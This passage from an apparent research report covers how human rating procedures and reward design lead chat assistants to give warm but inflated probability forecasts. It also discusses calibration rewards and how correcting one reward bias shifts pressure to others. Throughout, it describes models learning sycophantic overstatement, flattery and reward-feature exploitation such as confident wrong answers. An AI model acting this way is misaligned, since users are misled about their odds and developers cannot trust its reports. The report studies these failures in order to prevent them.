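1. They had 27 raters mark 632 stories, with each rater scoring only one criterion, so that no rater could carry an impression from one score to the next. The pattern remained.
2. They reworded criteria that overlapped. For example, a story with "a beginning and a complication" almost automatically contained "two or more connected ideas", which earned the same level on another criterion. This reduced the pattern only modestly.
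3. They gave each criterion as many levels as raters could actually tell apart, such as three for paragraphing and seven for vocabulary. The bunching disappeared, and it stayed away for three years after appearing in each of the previous five.

The final version also had some new criteria and descriptions, so the number of levels may not fully explain the improvement. Still, the experiment shows that separate raters won't produce independent scores if the criteria overlap. A tone criterion such as "leaves the user hopeful about the result" would overlap with accuracy, since a higher forecast leaves most people more hopeful.

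Mercor's template includes a sample form for reviewing answers that people have written as training examples. It sensibly lists factual accuracy and tone as separate criteria, and it judges tone by whether it matches a style guide that asks for friendly but not excessive enthusiasm. But every criterion has the same three grades (major errors, minor errors and perfect), which is the kind of uniform grid that Humphry and Heldsinger warn about. The form also does not explain how to grade a probability. A better form for forecasts might ask whether the tone is cold, neutral or warm, and then ask for the probability the answer states and the one the evidence supports. Because the tone question takes a word and the others take numbers, raters could not easily repeat the same answer out of habit.

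### Changes to the rating procedure

Besides rewording the form, a developer can change who judges what, the order of the judgments, and what raters see. Each of these changes addresses a different fault, and several are untested.

| Change | Fault it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate accuracy before tone | An early liking for the tone influences the factual check | The accuracy verdict may influence the tone score | Order affects similar ratings; untested for inflated forecasts |
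| Use different raters for tone and accuracy | One score influences the other | More people must read each answer | Less overlap between scores in essay marking |
| Rate accuracy on a neutral rewrite | Warm wording influences the factual check | The rewrite may change the claim | Untested |
| Extract the stated probability and compare it with a known rate | Raters misjudge or never check the odds | Works only where a rate exists | Untested as a remedy for inflation |
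| Add check questions with known answers | Raters do not apply the guideline | Time, and raters may learn to spot them | Common in essay marking; untested for inflation |

Rating accuracy first is the easiest change. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) shows how much such details can matter, citing earlier research on tweets in which people marked 40.0% as offensive when the questions about hate speech and offensive language shared a screen, but 33.8% in a version that asked the questions in a different order. For AI judges, the anchoring effect that Stureborg and colleagues found is another reason to put the more important judgement first.

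Some evidence counts against rating accuracy first. In its review of earlier research, *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) mentions a study in which essay raters talked through their decisions. The study recommended giving the overall score before the specific ones. Rating accuracy first could also make tone scores less reliable, because a rater who has just marked a forecast as wrong may find its friendly opening irritating. For a developer worried about inflated claims, though, that error is safer than letting tone influence accuracy scores.

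Using different raters for each quality has more direct support. Lai and colleagues compared two ways of scoring 2,000 student essays on idea development, organisation, voice and conventions such as spelling. In one, four groups of 40 raters scored one quality each. In the other, a single group of 40 scored all four. The correlations between qualities averaged about 0.54 when different people gave the scores (ranging from 0.42 to 0.62) and about 0.67 when the same person did (0.55 to 0.75). The essays were the same in both cases, so the increase probably reflects a halo effect. However, the researchers did not assign raters to groups at random, so other explanations are possible.

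Having one rater score every quality is cheaper, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge, which is why it is more common. For a chat assistant, the extra cost of separate raters might be manageable, because almost anyone can judge whether an answer is friendly and a developer could reserve specialists for judging accuracy. The specialists would also never see the instruction about encouragement, so they couldn't misread it.

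Raters who score only accuracy would still see the friendly opening. Lai and colleagues found signs that even raters who scored a single quality were influenced by something the qualities had in common, and they called for research on whether other aspects of an essay affect such scores. To address this, a language model would rewrite the answer neutrally, reducing "Well done for getting this finished, and I hope it goes well. Your chance is about 70%" to "Your chance is about 70%", and the accuracy rater would see only the rewrite.

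The rewrite can change the forecast. Removing the warmth from the four grant answers is easy because the kind words and the number are in separate sentences. "I'd be surprised if they didn't love this" is harder to rewrite because it is both a compliment and a prediction. The model might delete it as warmth, so that the rater never sees an inflated claim, or turn it into "You will probably be funded", so that the rater may judge a firmer claim than the answer made. A developer would have to compare a sample of rewrites with the originals and keep any sentence that could affect the user's estimate of their chances.

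A further step is to have a program extract the probability and do the comparison. The program records the answer's estimate of 70%, looks up the acceptance rate of 20%, and reports an overstatement of 50 points. How much anyone likes the answer can't affect the subtraction. But this works only for questions with a published rate, and someone has to decide what number "a strong chance" stands for. If the program skips such phrases, inflation would move from numbers into words, as in the earlier example of a detector that caught only numerical overstatement.

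A language model could interpret the phrases, but the developer would then need to check its interpretations against people's. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set a useful standard for a different kind of automatic measure, such as one that detects whether a sentence offers emotional validation. They would discard a measure that sorts text into categories unless its agreement with independent reference labels exceeds 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

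People who check a probability the model has extracted should write down their own reading before seeing the model's, rather than just looking at its figure and clicking "approve". In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make them faster, but made them more confident and pulled their labels strongly towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to grade language models, the models' scores on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

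Developers can find raters who ignore or misunderstand the guideline by mixing in check questions with known answers and seeing who gets them wrong. Lai and colleagues used a similar test before scoring began, requiring each rater to match experts' scores exactly on at least 80% of the essays in two out of three practice sets. Even after passing, two raters who scored an essay for the same quality on a four-level scale gave exactly the same score only 54% to 61% of the time.

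For forecasts, a check question could pair an inflated answer with an accurate one, both about a funder whose acceptance rate the rater can look up. The inflated answer should be the warmer one in some pairs and the plainer one in others, or raters will learn to reject warmth. The developer also has to decide what to do with raters who fail these checks. Removing raters can change the results considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. Retraining raters who fail may be better than removing them, at least if the check questions show that many have misread the same sentence.

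### When better instructions raise agreement

Meta's researchers reported an unusually clear improvement from rewriting rater instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) required reliable human judgements to test AI judges on questions that combine text and images. For general questions, three people judged whether each of two answers was correct and then which was better. They often disagreed in early trials, partly because some raters flagged points nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

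After several trials, the researchers told raters to concentrate on major errors and omissions. Raters could now count something as an error only if it was objectively wrong, and they could fail an answer for leaving out something important even if everything it included was true. The share of correctness judgements on which all three raters agreed rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement about which answer was better rose from 63% to 75%.

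The final instructions follow the order recommended above. Raters first report whether each answer contains major errors, omissions or inaccuracies, choosing "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", and briefly explain any problem. They then compare the answers on broader qualities such as helpfulness and depth. When only one answer in a pair was correct, the researchers treated it as the preferred answer. They used raters' broader preferences only when both answers were correct or both were incorrect.

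Much of this would suit forecasts. Treating omissions as errors gives raters a reason to mark down a cheerful reply that leaves out the acceptance rate. When nobody can find the rate, "I don't know" is a better response than a guess. Requiring an explanation might also reveal that a rater never looked for it. The focus on major errors is less suitable, because a rater could reasonably decide that writing "a good chance" instead of "a fair chance" is not a major error. A model trained on enough such decisions would learn that mild inflation is acceptable.

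Raters can also agree and still be wrong, as when three of them all mistakenly think 70% sounds about right for a grant application. Instructions can raise agreement by telling raters to overlook difficult cases, which may explain some of the improvement in Meta's trials. Practice may also explain some of it, since the researchers revised the instructions over successive trials and did not randomly assign raters to the old and new versions. The raters were specialists paid $250 an hour, so the same wording might help ordinary crowdworkers less.

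Other fields have had the same problem. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review from November 2026, describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly, but their ratings were too lenient and showed halo effects. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), which concerns labels produced by language models, calls agreement with human raters necessary but not sufficient and recommends validation against the truth as well. A guideline about forecasts can be tested this way by including some questions with known odds and counting how often raters pick the inflated answer.

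### A test to run before using the guideline

A developer can test the effect of a tone rule before paying for thousands of labels by randomly assigning raters to three groups. One group gets no tone rule, and another gets "Prefer encouraging answers". The third group, which is an addition to the earlier comparison, gets the rewritten rule with its clause about odds and facts.

All three groups judge the same matched pairs, such as the warm 20% answer against the warm 70% one, and the measure is how often the inflated answer wins. These are some results the developer might see:

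| No tone rule | Tone rule | Tone rule with accuracy clause | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | The tone rule favours inflation, and the clause prevents it |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | The tone rule favours inflation, and the clause does not help |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | Raters already favour good news, and the clause corrects this |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | The tone rule has no large effect on these raters |

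A few additional pairs would guard against misleading results. Pairs that differ only in tone would show whether raters noticed the tone rule. If the warm answer doesn't win more often under that rule, a lack of inflation proves little. Pairs in which the higher forecast is the accurate one would show whether the accuracy clause has made raters too pessimistic. The test should also include both questions with odds that raters can look up and questions without, because the rule may do the most harm when raters can't check the answer.

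The number of judgements depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. A standard approximation for comparing two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here, n is the number of independent judgements in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true win rates are p₁ and p₂. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so a developer should plan for about 390 judgements per group. Measuring both the harm done by the tone rule and the benefit of the clause takes two comparisons, which require a stricter threshold and about 470 judgements per group.

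Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 50% to 55%, takes many more judgements, about 1,560 per group, and an effect that small could still matter. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 55% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. In the earlier example of training at a pressure of 4, that gap would raise the share of inflated answers from 30% to 49%, while the 0.4 gap from a 60% win rate would raise it to 68%. Even if the two win rates come out equal with 390 judgements per group, a developer has ruled out only effects larger than about seven points.

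These figures assume that every judgement is independent, which is true only if each rater judges one pair. In practice each rater would judge many, and someone who takes "encouraging" to mean good news will do so every time. The Kish design effect, a standard correction from survey research, shows how many more judgements this requires:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula m is the number of judgements per rater, and ρ measures how alike one rater's judgements are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. Suppose ρ is 0.1:

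| Judgements per rater | Design effect | Judgements needed per group | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 390 | 390 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 741 | 75 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,131 | 57 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 2,301 | 47 |

The test would need at least 39 raters in each group, however many pairs each rater judges. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a small pilot would give a better estimate. The groups in the driving game would be far too small for this test.

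The matched pairs also need to cover different subjects. If every pair is about the same grant, the result may depend on something peculiar to that question. A developer could write pairs on subjects such as job applications, medical recoveries and small businesses, and analyse the results with a statistical model that allows for differences between questions as well as between raters.

A company that already employs raters could do all of this. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* had three randomised conditions and more than 7,000 labels. Its researchers registered their plan in advance, and doing the same would be wise here.

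The same test works for AI judges, with several models in place of the raters and a few paraphrases of each rule. Evidence on whether phrasing matters is mixed. *The signal is the ceiling* cites an experiment with 100 versions of a prompt, from a 32-word telegraphic one to 563 words of Shakespearean prose, in which the wording had minimal effect on how well the ratings correlated with the measure of interest. Yagubyan's results, however, are a reason to test several phrasings.

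### Raters under strain

Many developers will skip the randomised test and compare labels from before and after they introduced a tone rule. Mercor's recommendation to number each version of the instructions and record which version raters used for each label makes this comparison possible. But other things may have changed at the same time, including the raters' working conditions.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and that spend longer on the user's feelings before suggesting what to do. If so, raters could begin to favour comforting answers whatever their guideline says, and a developer might wrongly blame the tone rule.

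This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. The evidence that data work can cause psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see violent or abusive material for long periods. Much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers, although some may also do moderation or safety labelling, or read distressing prompts while comparing answers. Nobody has shown that strain changed the preferences in any particular dataset.

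The paper uses a simple calculation to estimate how large the effect might be. If strain affects a fraction f of the labels and raises the chance of preferring a validating answer by δ, the overall win rate rises by f × δ. In an example with invented numbers, strain affects 20% of labels and shifts preference by 15 points. The win rate then rises three points, from 50% to 53%, which gives the validating answer a reward advantage of about 0.12. A modest amount of strain therefore wouldn't produce a ten-point rise by itself.

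More labels would not remove this bias, because raters share it, and a check on agreement would miss it if most raters work under similar conditions. Shared conditions also make the data less informative than they look. In another of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group are slightly correlated (ρ = 0.1). Together, these raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

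The developer can solve most of this by assigning individuals to the three groups at random. Each group will then contain about the same number of tired or distressed people, so strain can't explain a difference between the groups. It is better to randomise within each company and shift. Giving the tone rule to one labelling company and the neutral guideline to another would not work, since the companies may differ in pay, workload and the material their staff see.

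A developer who has only old labels can use timing and subject matter to distinguish the effect of a tone rule from that of exposure to distressing content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validation grows as they see more distressing content, and that it shows most strongly in the trained model on prompts about trauma or loneliness and only weakly on neutral requests for information. A tone rule should instead affect ratings from the day raters first read it, on questions about grants as well as bereavement. Their hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topic, model and guideline.

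Only the companies hold the records needed to check the link with exposure, such as what each rater saw and when. For outsiders, the paper proposes an audit of finished models with 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases. Researchers would measure, for example, how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation it gives relative to practical suggestions. A pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly released model. It could show whether the measures work and whether the pattern grows stronger during training, but not whether strained raters caused it.

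Even if the hypothesis is right, a strained rater could prefer validation without preferring inflated odds such as the 70% figure. "Waiting to hear must be exhausting", for example, validates the applicant's feelings and makes no forecast. Matched pairs with the same sympathetic opening would separate the two preferences. To learn whether a tone rule affects strained raters more, the developer could also record how long each rater had been working and how much distressing material they had recently seen, then compare the rule's effect at different levels of exposure.

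## Training on separate signals for tone and accuracy

A developer who collects separate ratings of tone and accuracy still has to combine them into one number, because training requires a single reward for each answer. How the developer combines them determines whether a warm tone can make up for an inflated forecast.

### What separate scores contain

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the second of NVIDIA's public HelpSteer datasets of human ratings. About 1,000 people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a scale from 0 to 4. At least three people rated each answer, and the final dataset contains 21,362 answers. None of the five scales measures tone, so the closest comparison to tone and accuracy is between helpfulness and correctness.

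The helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 had a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in the first HelpSteer dataset. This means one rating accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other, up from 73%. The data contains few answers that are helpful but wrong, or correct but unhelpful, so the two scores give a reward model little separate information.

Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy mattered more to helpfulness because nearly all the newer answers were coherent. A halo effect may also have contributed, since the same people scored both accuracy and helpfulness. But helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity, so raters did not simply repeat one score across the form.

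The HelpSteer2 reward models predict all five ratings and add them up with fixed weights. For the larger model, the weights were 0.30 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. The researchers chose the weights that gave the best result on RewardBench, but using helpfulness alone lowered that result by only 1%. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) used a newer base model and got a slightly better result from helpfulness alone (93.0) than from all five ratings (92.4). They also say that a single score avoids conflicts between qualities. RewardBench was not designed to test for inflated forecasts, so it could easily fail to show the benefit of a separate accuracy score.

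NVIDIA's next preference dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has no separate scores. It contains more than 40,000 comparisons in which raters gave an overall preference from −3 to 3 and a reason of 10 to 50 words. A rater can mention a friendly tone in the reason, but the preference score doesn't show how much the tone affected it.

ArmoRM, one of the reward models that Leng and colleagues found to favour high stated confidence, keeps many scores and varies their weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict 19 ratings from eight datasets. A small network reads the user's prompt and chooses weights that add up to 1, so that safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a maths problem. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the researchers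 also subtracted a share of the verbosity score from each:

final score = sum of weight × (rating − λ × verbosity)

They subtracted a multiple, λ, of the verbosity score from each rating, and set λ separately for each one so that the adjusted rating had no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. A developer could subtract a multiple of the warmth score from an accuracy score in the same way, to reduce the halo effect of warmth on accuracy ratings.

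ArmoRM's design has two weaknesses for this purpose. The network learns its weights from ordinary preference pairs, so if raters chose warm, inflated answers in those pairs, it could learn to give accuracy little weight on personal questions. It also sets the weights from the prompt alone, so it can give accuracy more weight in every answer to the grant question, but it cannot lower the score for warmth only in the answer that overstates the odds.

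A model may also use much of the same processing to produce separate scores. In a small analysis of ArmoRM, *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the internal directions associated with four qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. Their similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

### Adding scores or setting a threshold

Suppose warmth is worth 1 point and the developer subtracts the expected Brier score, multiplied by a weight a:

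reward = warmth − a × Brier score

With a as the weight on accuracy, the warm 70% answer scores 1 − 0.41a and the plain 20% answer scores −0.16a. The plain answer therefore scores higher than the inflated one only if a is above 4. The warm 20% answer scores 1 − 0.16a, which is higher than the warm 70% answer's score at any positive weight.

Small overstatements are much harder to outweigh, because the Brier score squares the error. A warm answer that gives the applicant a 30% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.17, only 0.01 worse than the honest forecast of 20%. The warm answer therefore beats a plain, honest one unless accuracy has a weight above 100.

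A gate instead gives credit for warmth only if the answer is accurate enough, for example if the forecast is within 10 points of the acceptance rate. (Wang and colleagues call ArmoRM's weighting network a "gating" layer, but it has no such threshold.) The table compares the two methods.

| Answer | Weighted sum, a = 1 | Weighted sum, a = 8 | Gate, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm 20% | 0.84 | −0.28 | 0.84 |
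| Plain 20% | −0.16 | −1.28 | −0.16 |
| Warm 70% | 0.59 | −2.28 | −0.41 |
| Plain 70% | −0.41 | −3.28 | −0.41 |

With the gate, the plain 20% answer beats the warm 70% answer even if accuracy doesn't have a large weight. But the threshold has to be set on a forecast's distance from the best available forecast, not on its Brier score. If a funder accepts half of all applications, an honest forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A gate that required a score of 0.17 or lower would reject that forecast and every other honest forecast for that funder's applicants.

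A gate also makes the reward change abruptly at the threshold. A warm forecast of 30% passes, while one of 31% loses the whole point for warmth, so a small error in the accuracy measure can change the reward a great deal. Mild inflation that stays below the threshold is barely penalised. A developer could make the change less abrupt by increasing the credit for warmth gradually as accuracy improves.

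Both methods rank the warm 20% answer first, so warmth and accuracy conflict only when the policy rarely or never produces such an answer. Suppose half of a base policy's answers are warm and inflated and half are plain and calibrated. Under the weighted sum with a weight of 1, training at a pressure of 4 raises the inflated share from 50% to 95%. If the base policy's answers are instead split equally among warm 20%, plain 20% and warm 70%, the same training lowers the inflated share from 33% to 27% and makes 72% of answers both warm and calibrated. Adding warm, accurate examples before reinforcement learning may therefore help as much as adjusting the weights.

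### Rewarding honest probabilities

All these calculations assume that the developer can score accuracy. When a question has a known answer, a program can do this without a rater. The usual reward in such training is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a justified answer, and a confident mistake gets the same reward as a hesitant one.

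Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence, q, and subtracted a Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. Averaging over both outcomes gives:

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is a penalty that disappears only when q, the model's stated chance of being right, equals p, its true chance. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27. The first term grows with p, so among answers whose stated chance is accurate, the one most likely to be correct gets the highest average reward.

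Not every reward for calibration has the second property. If the developer rewarded calibration alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for correctness doesn't prevent this under every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, for example, sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. Under that rule, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues proved that the combined reward works for the Brier score and for other proper scoring rules whose penalties have a suitable limit.

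They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, which gave the model good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
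|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on the familiar task with almost no loss of accuracy. On maths problems, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered the error on the familiar task only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

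On unfamiliar tasks, an error of 0.21 is still large. The model sometimes gave several contradictory answers to the same question and was highly confident in each. An assistant trained this way on trivia could still be overconfident about grant applications.

Later researchers have kept the scoring rule and changed what it applies to. *RL-ARC* (2026) measures confidence in the reasoning as well as in the final answer, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a range of possible answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that making a model write its confidence as text has drawbacks, and proposes a different way to read it out. A hidden readout would solve only part of the problem for an assistant, which could still tell the applicant "you have a strong chance" when the readout is 20%.

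The grant question also differs from these tests because the probability is itself the answer. A developer could drop the point for correctness and only subtract (p − y)², using past applications whose results are known. Over many applications to the same funder, forecasts of 20% would receive a higher reward than forecasts of 70%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that applied outcome-based training to forecasting.

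For many questions about a user's future, no outcome is available. An applicant may never report back, a career change may take ten years to judge, and nobody learns what would have happened if the user had chosen differently. The outcomes developers do receive may also be misleading. Suppose 20% of applicants succeed, but successful applicants are twice as likely to report their result. Successes then make up 33% of the reports, and a model trained on them would score best by giving everyone the inflated estimate of 33%, even though the scoring rule was working correctly.

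### Training on matched pairs

A developer can also make sure that tone no longer predicts whether a forecast is inflated. Matched pairs do this, and when the evidence includes an acceptance rate, the developer can label them without asking a rater which forecast is better. For the funder that accepts 20% of applications, the training set might include these pairs:

| Preferred | Rejected | What the pair teaches |
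|---|---|---|
| Warm 20% | Warm 70% | Inflation lowers the score of a warm answer |
| Plain 20% | Plain 70% | Inflation lowers the score of a plain answer |
| Warm 20% | Plain 20% | Warmth raises the score of an accurate answer |
| Plain 20% | Warm 70% | Accuracy matters more than warmth |

The last pair matters because the first three do not determine how large the penalty for inflation should be relative to the bonus for warmth. A reward model could fit the labels on those three pairs with a bonus of 1 for warmth and a penalty of 0.5 for inflation, and it would then still score the warm 70% answer above the plain 20% one. Fitting the label on the last pair requires a penalty larger than the bonus.

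But with only these pairs, the reward model might learn that "70%" is a bad answer to any question. The developer can prevent this by repeating the pairs with a funder that accepts 70% of applications, which makes the 70% answers the accurate ones. A reward model that scored answers only by the number would then be right about half the time on the pairs with different forecasts. To do better, it has to compare the forecast with the acceptance rate.

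That still teaches the reward model mainly to check a figure it has been given. Most people who ask about their prospects supply a draft or a description of their situation, so the model also needs pairs that require weighing that kind of evidence. The developer can label those pairs reliably only with past results or careful expert estimates.

This training scheme is untested for inflated forecasts, although Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced several other biases with rewritten answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how developers of leading reward models selected training data to reduce a preference for long answers, and some of the models came to prefer short ones. This made them less likely to choose a long, correct maths solution over a short, wrong one. A similar overcorrection for inflated forecasts would make a reward model penalise good news that is true.

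### When correcting one bias strengthens another

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues more broadly that removing one feature from a reward does not remove the pressure to exploit others. Features of answers tend to occur together. Hedges make answers longer, for example, so a penalty on length also pushes the policy towards unhedged answers, which many reward models already score higher.

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but training then moves the policy towards different answers, whose features may be related differently. The paper proves that no test limited to the fixed collection can reliably show whether a correction has worked, even if the answers' true quality is known.

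The proof constructs four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test answers, and differ only in the policy at the start of training. In the first case, the correction improves the trained policy. In the second, it improves quality but also shifts another irrelevant feature. In the third, it shifts that feature and lowers quality, and in the fourth, it lowers quality without shifting the feature. Every test on the fixed collection of answers gives the same result in all four cases.

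To show the effect in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. They ran the training four times at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
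| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error on trivia | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became less accurate on open-ended questions while its stated confidence rose slightly. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both changes and judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left open-ended accuracy and stated confidence close to those of the original model, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

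Most of the damage was a loss of accuracy, although the paper describes this as pressure moving from length to confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from more wrong answers and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers suspect that the penalty removed hedges that already lowered the reward model's scores, but they did not test this. They used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and trivia accuracy under the largest penalty was uncertain (95% interval: 29% to 52%).

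A second experiment applied two published corrections for length to five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. One correction estimates how scores vary with length across a whole dataset and subtracts that trend. On general requests, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to different prompts. But a reward model chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Two of the models chose worse answers than before. The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes an internal direction for length. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five models, and four of them chose better answers.

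Length is also linked to sycophancy. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. Penalising length might therefore favour approval over criticism, although the Llama experiment found no significant change in how often the model gave in when a user challenged its answer.

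None of the 30 published works on correcting biases that the paper surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded without strengthening another bias. The paper recommends several additional checks:

- Test the correction on answers that the policy writes after training, or that the reward model selects from many candidates.
- Measure other features as well as the corrected one, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
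- Report how widely the scores spread before and after the correction. Halving every gap leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect as halving the optimisation pressure.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. An improvement at half strength suggests that the full version went too far. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried useful information.

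If a correction targets inflated forecasts, the second check should also cover praise and omissions. A policy that can no longer write "Your chance is about 70%" might instead call an ordinary proposal "unusually original", or wish the applicant luck without giving the acceptance rate.
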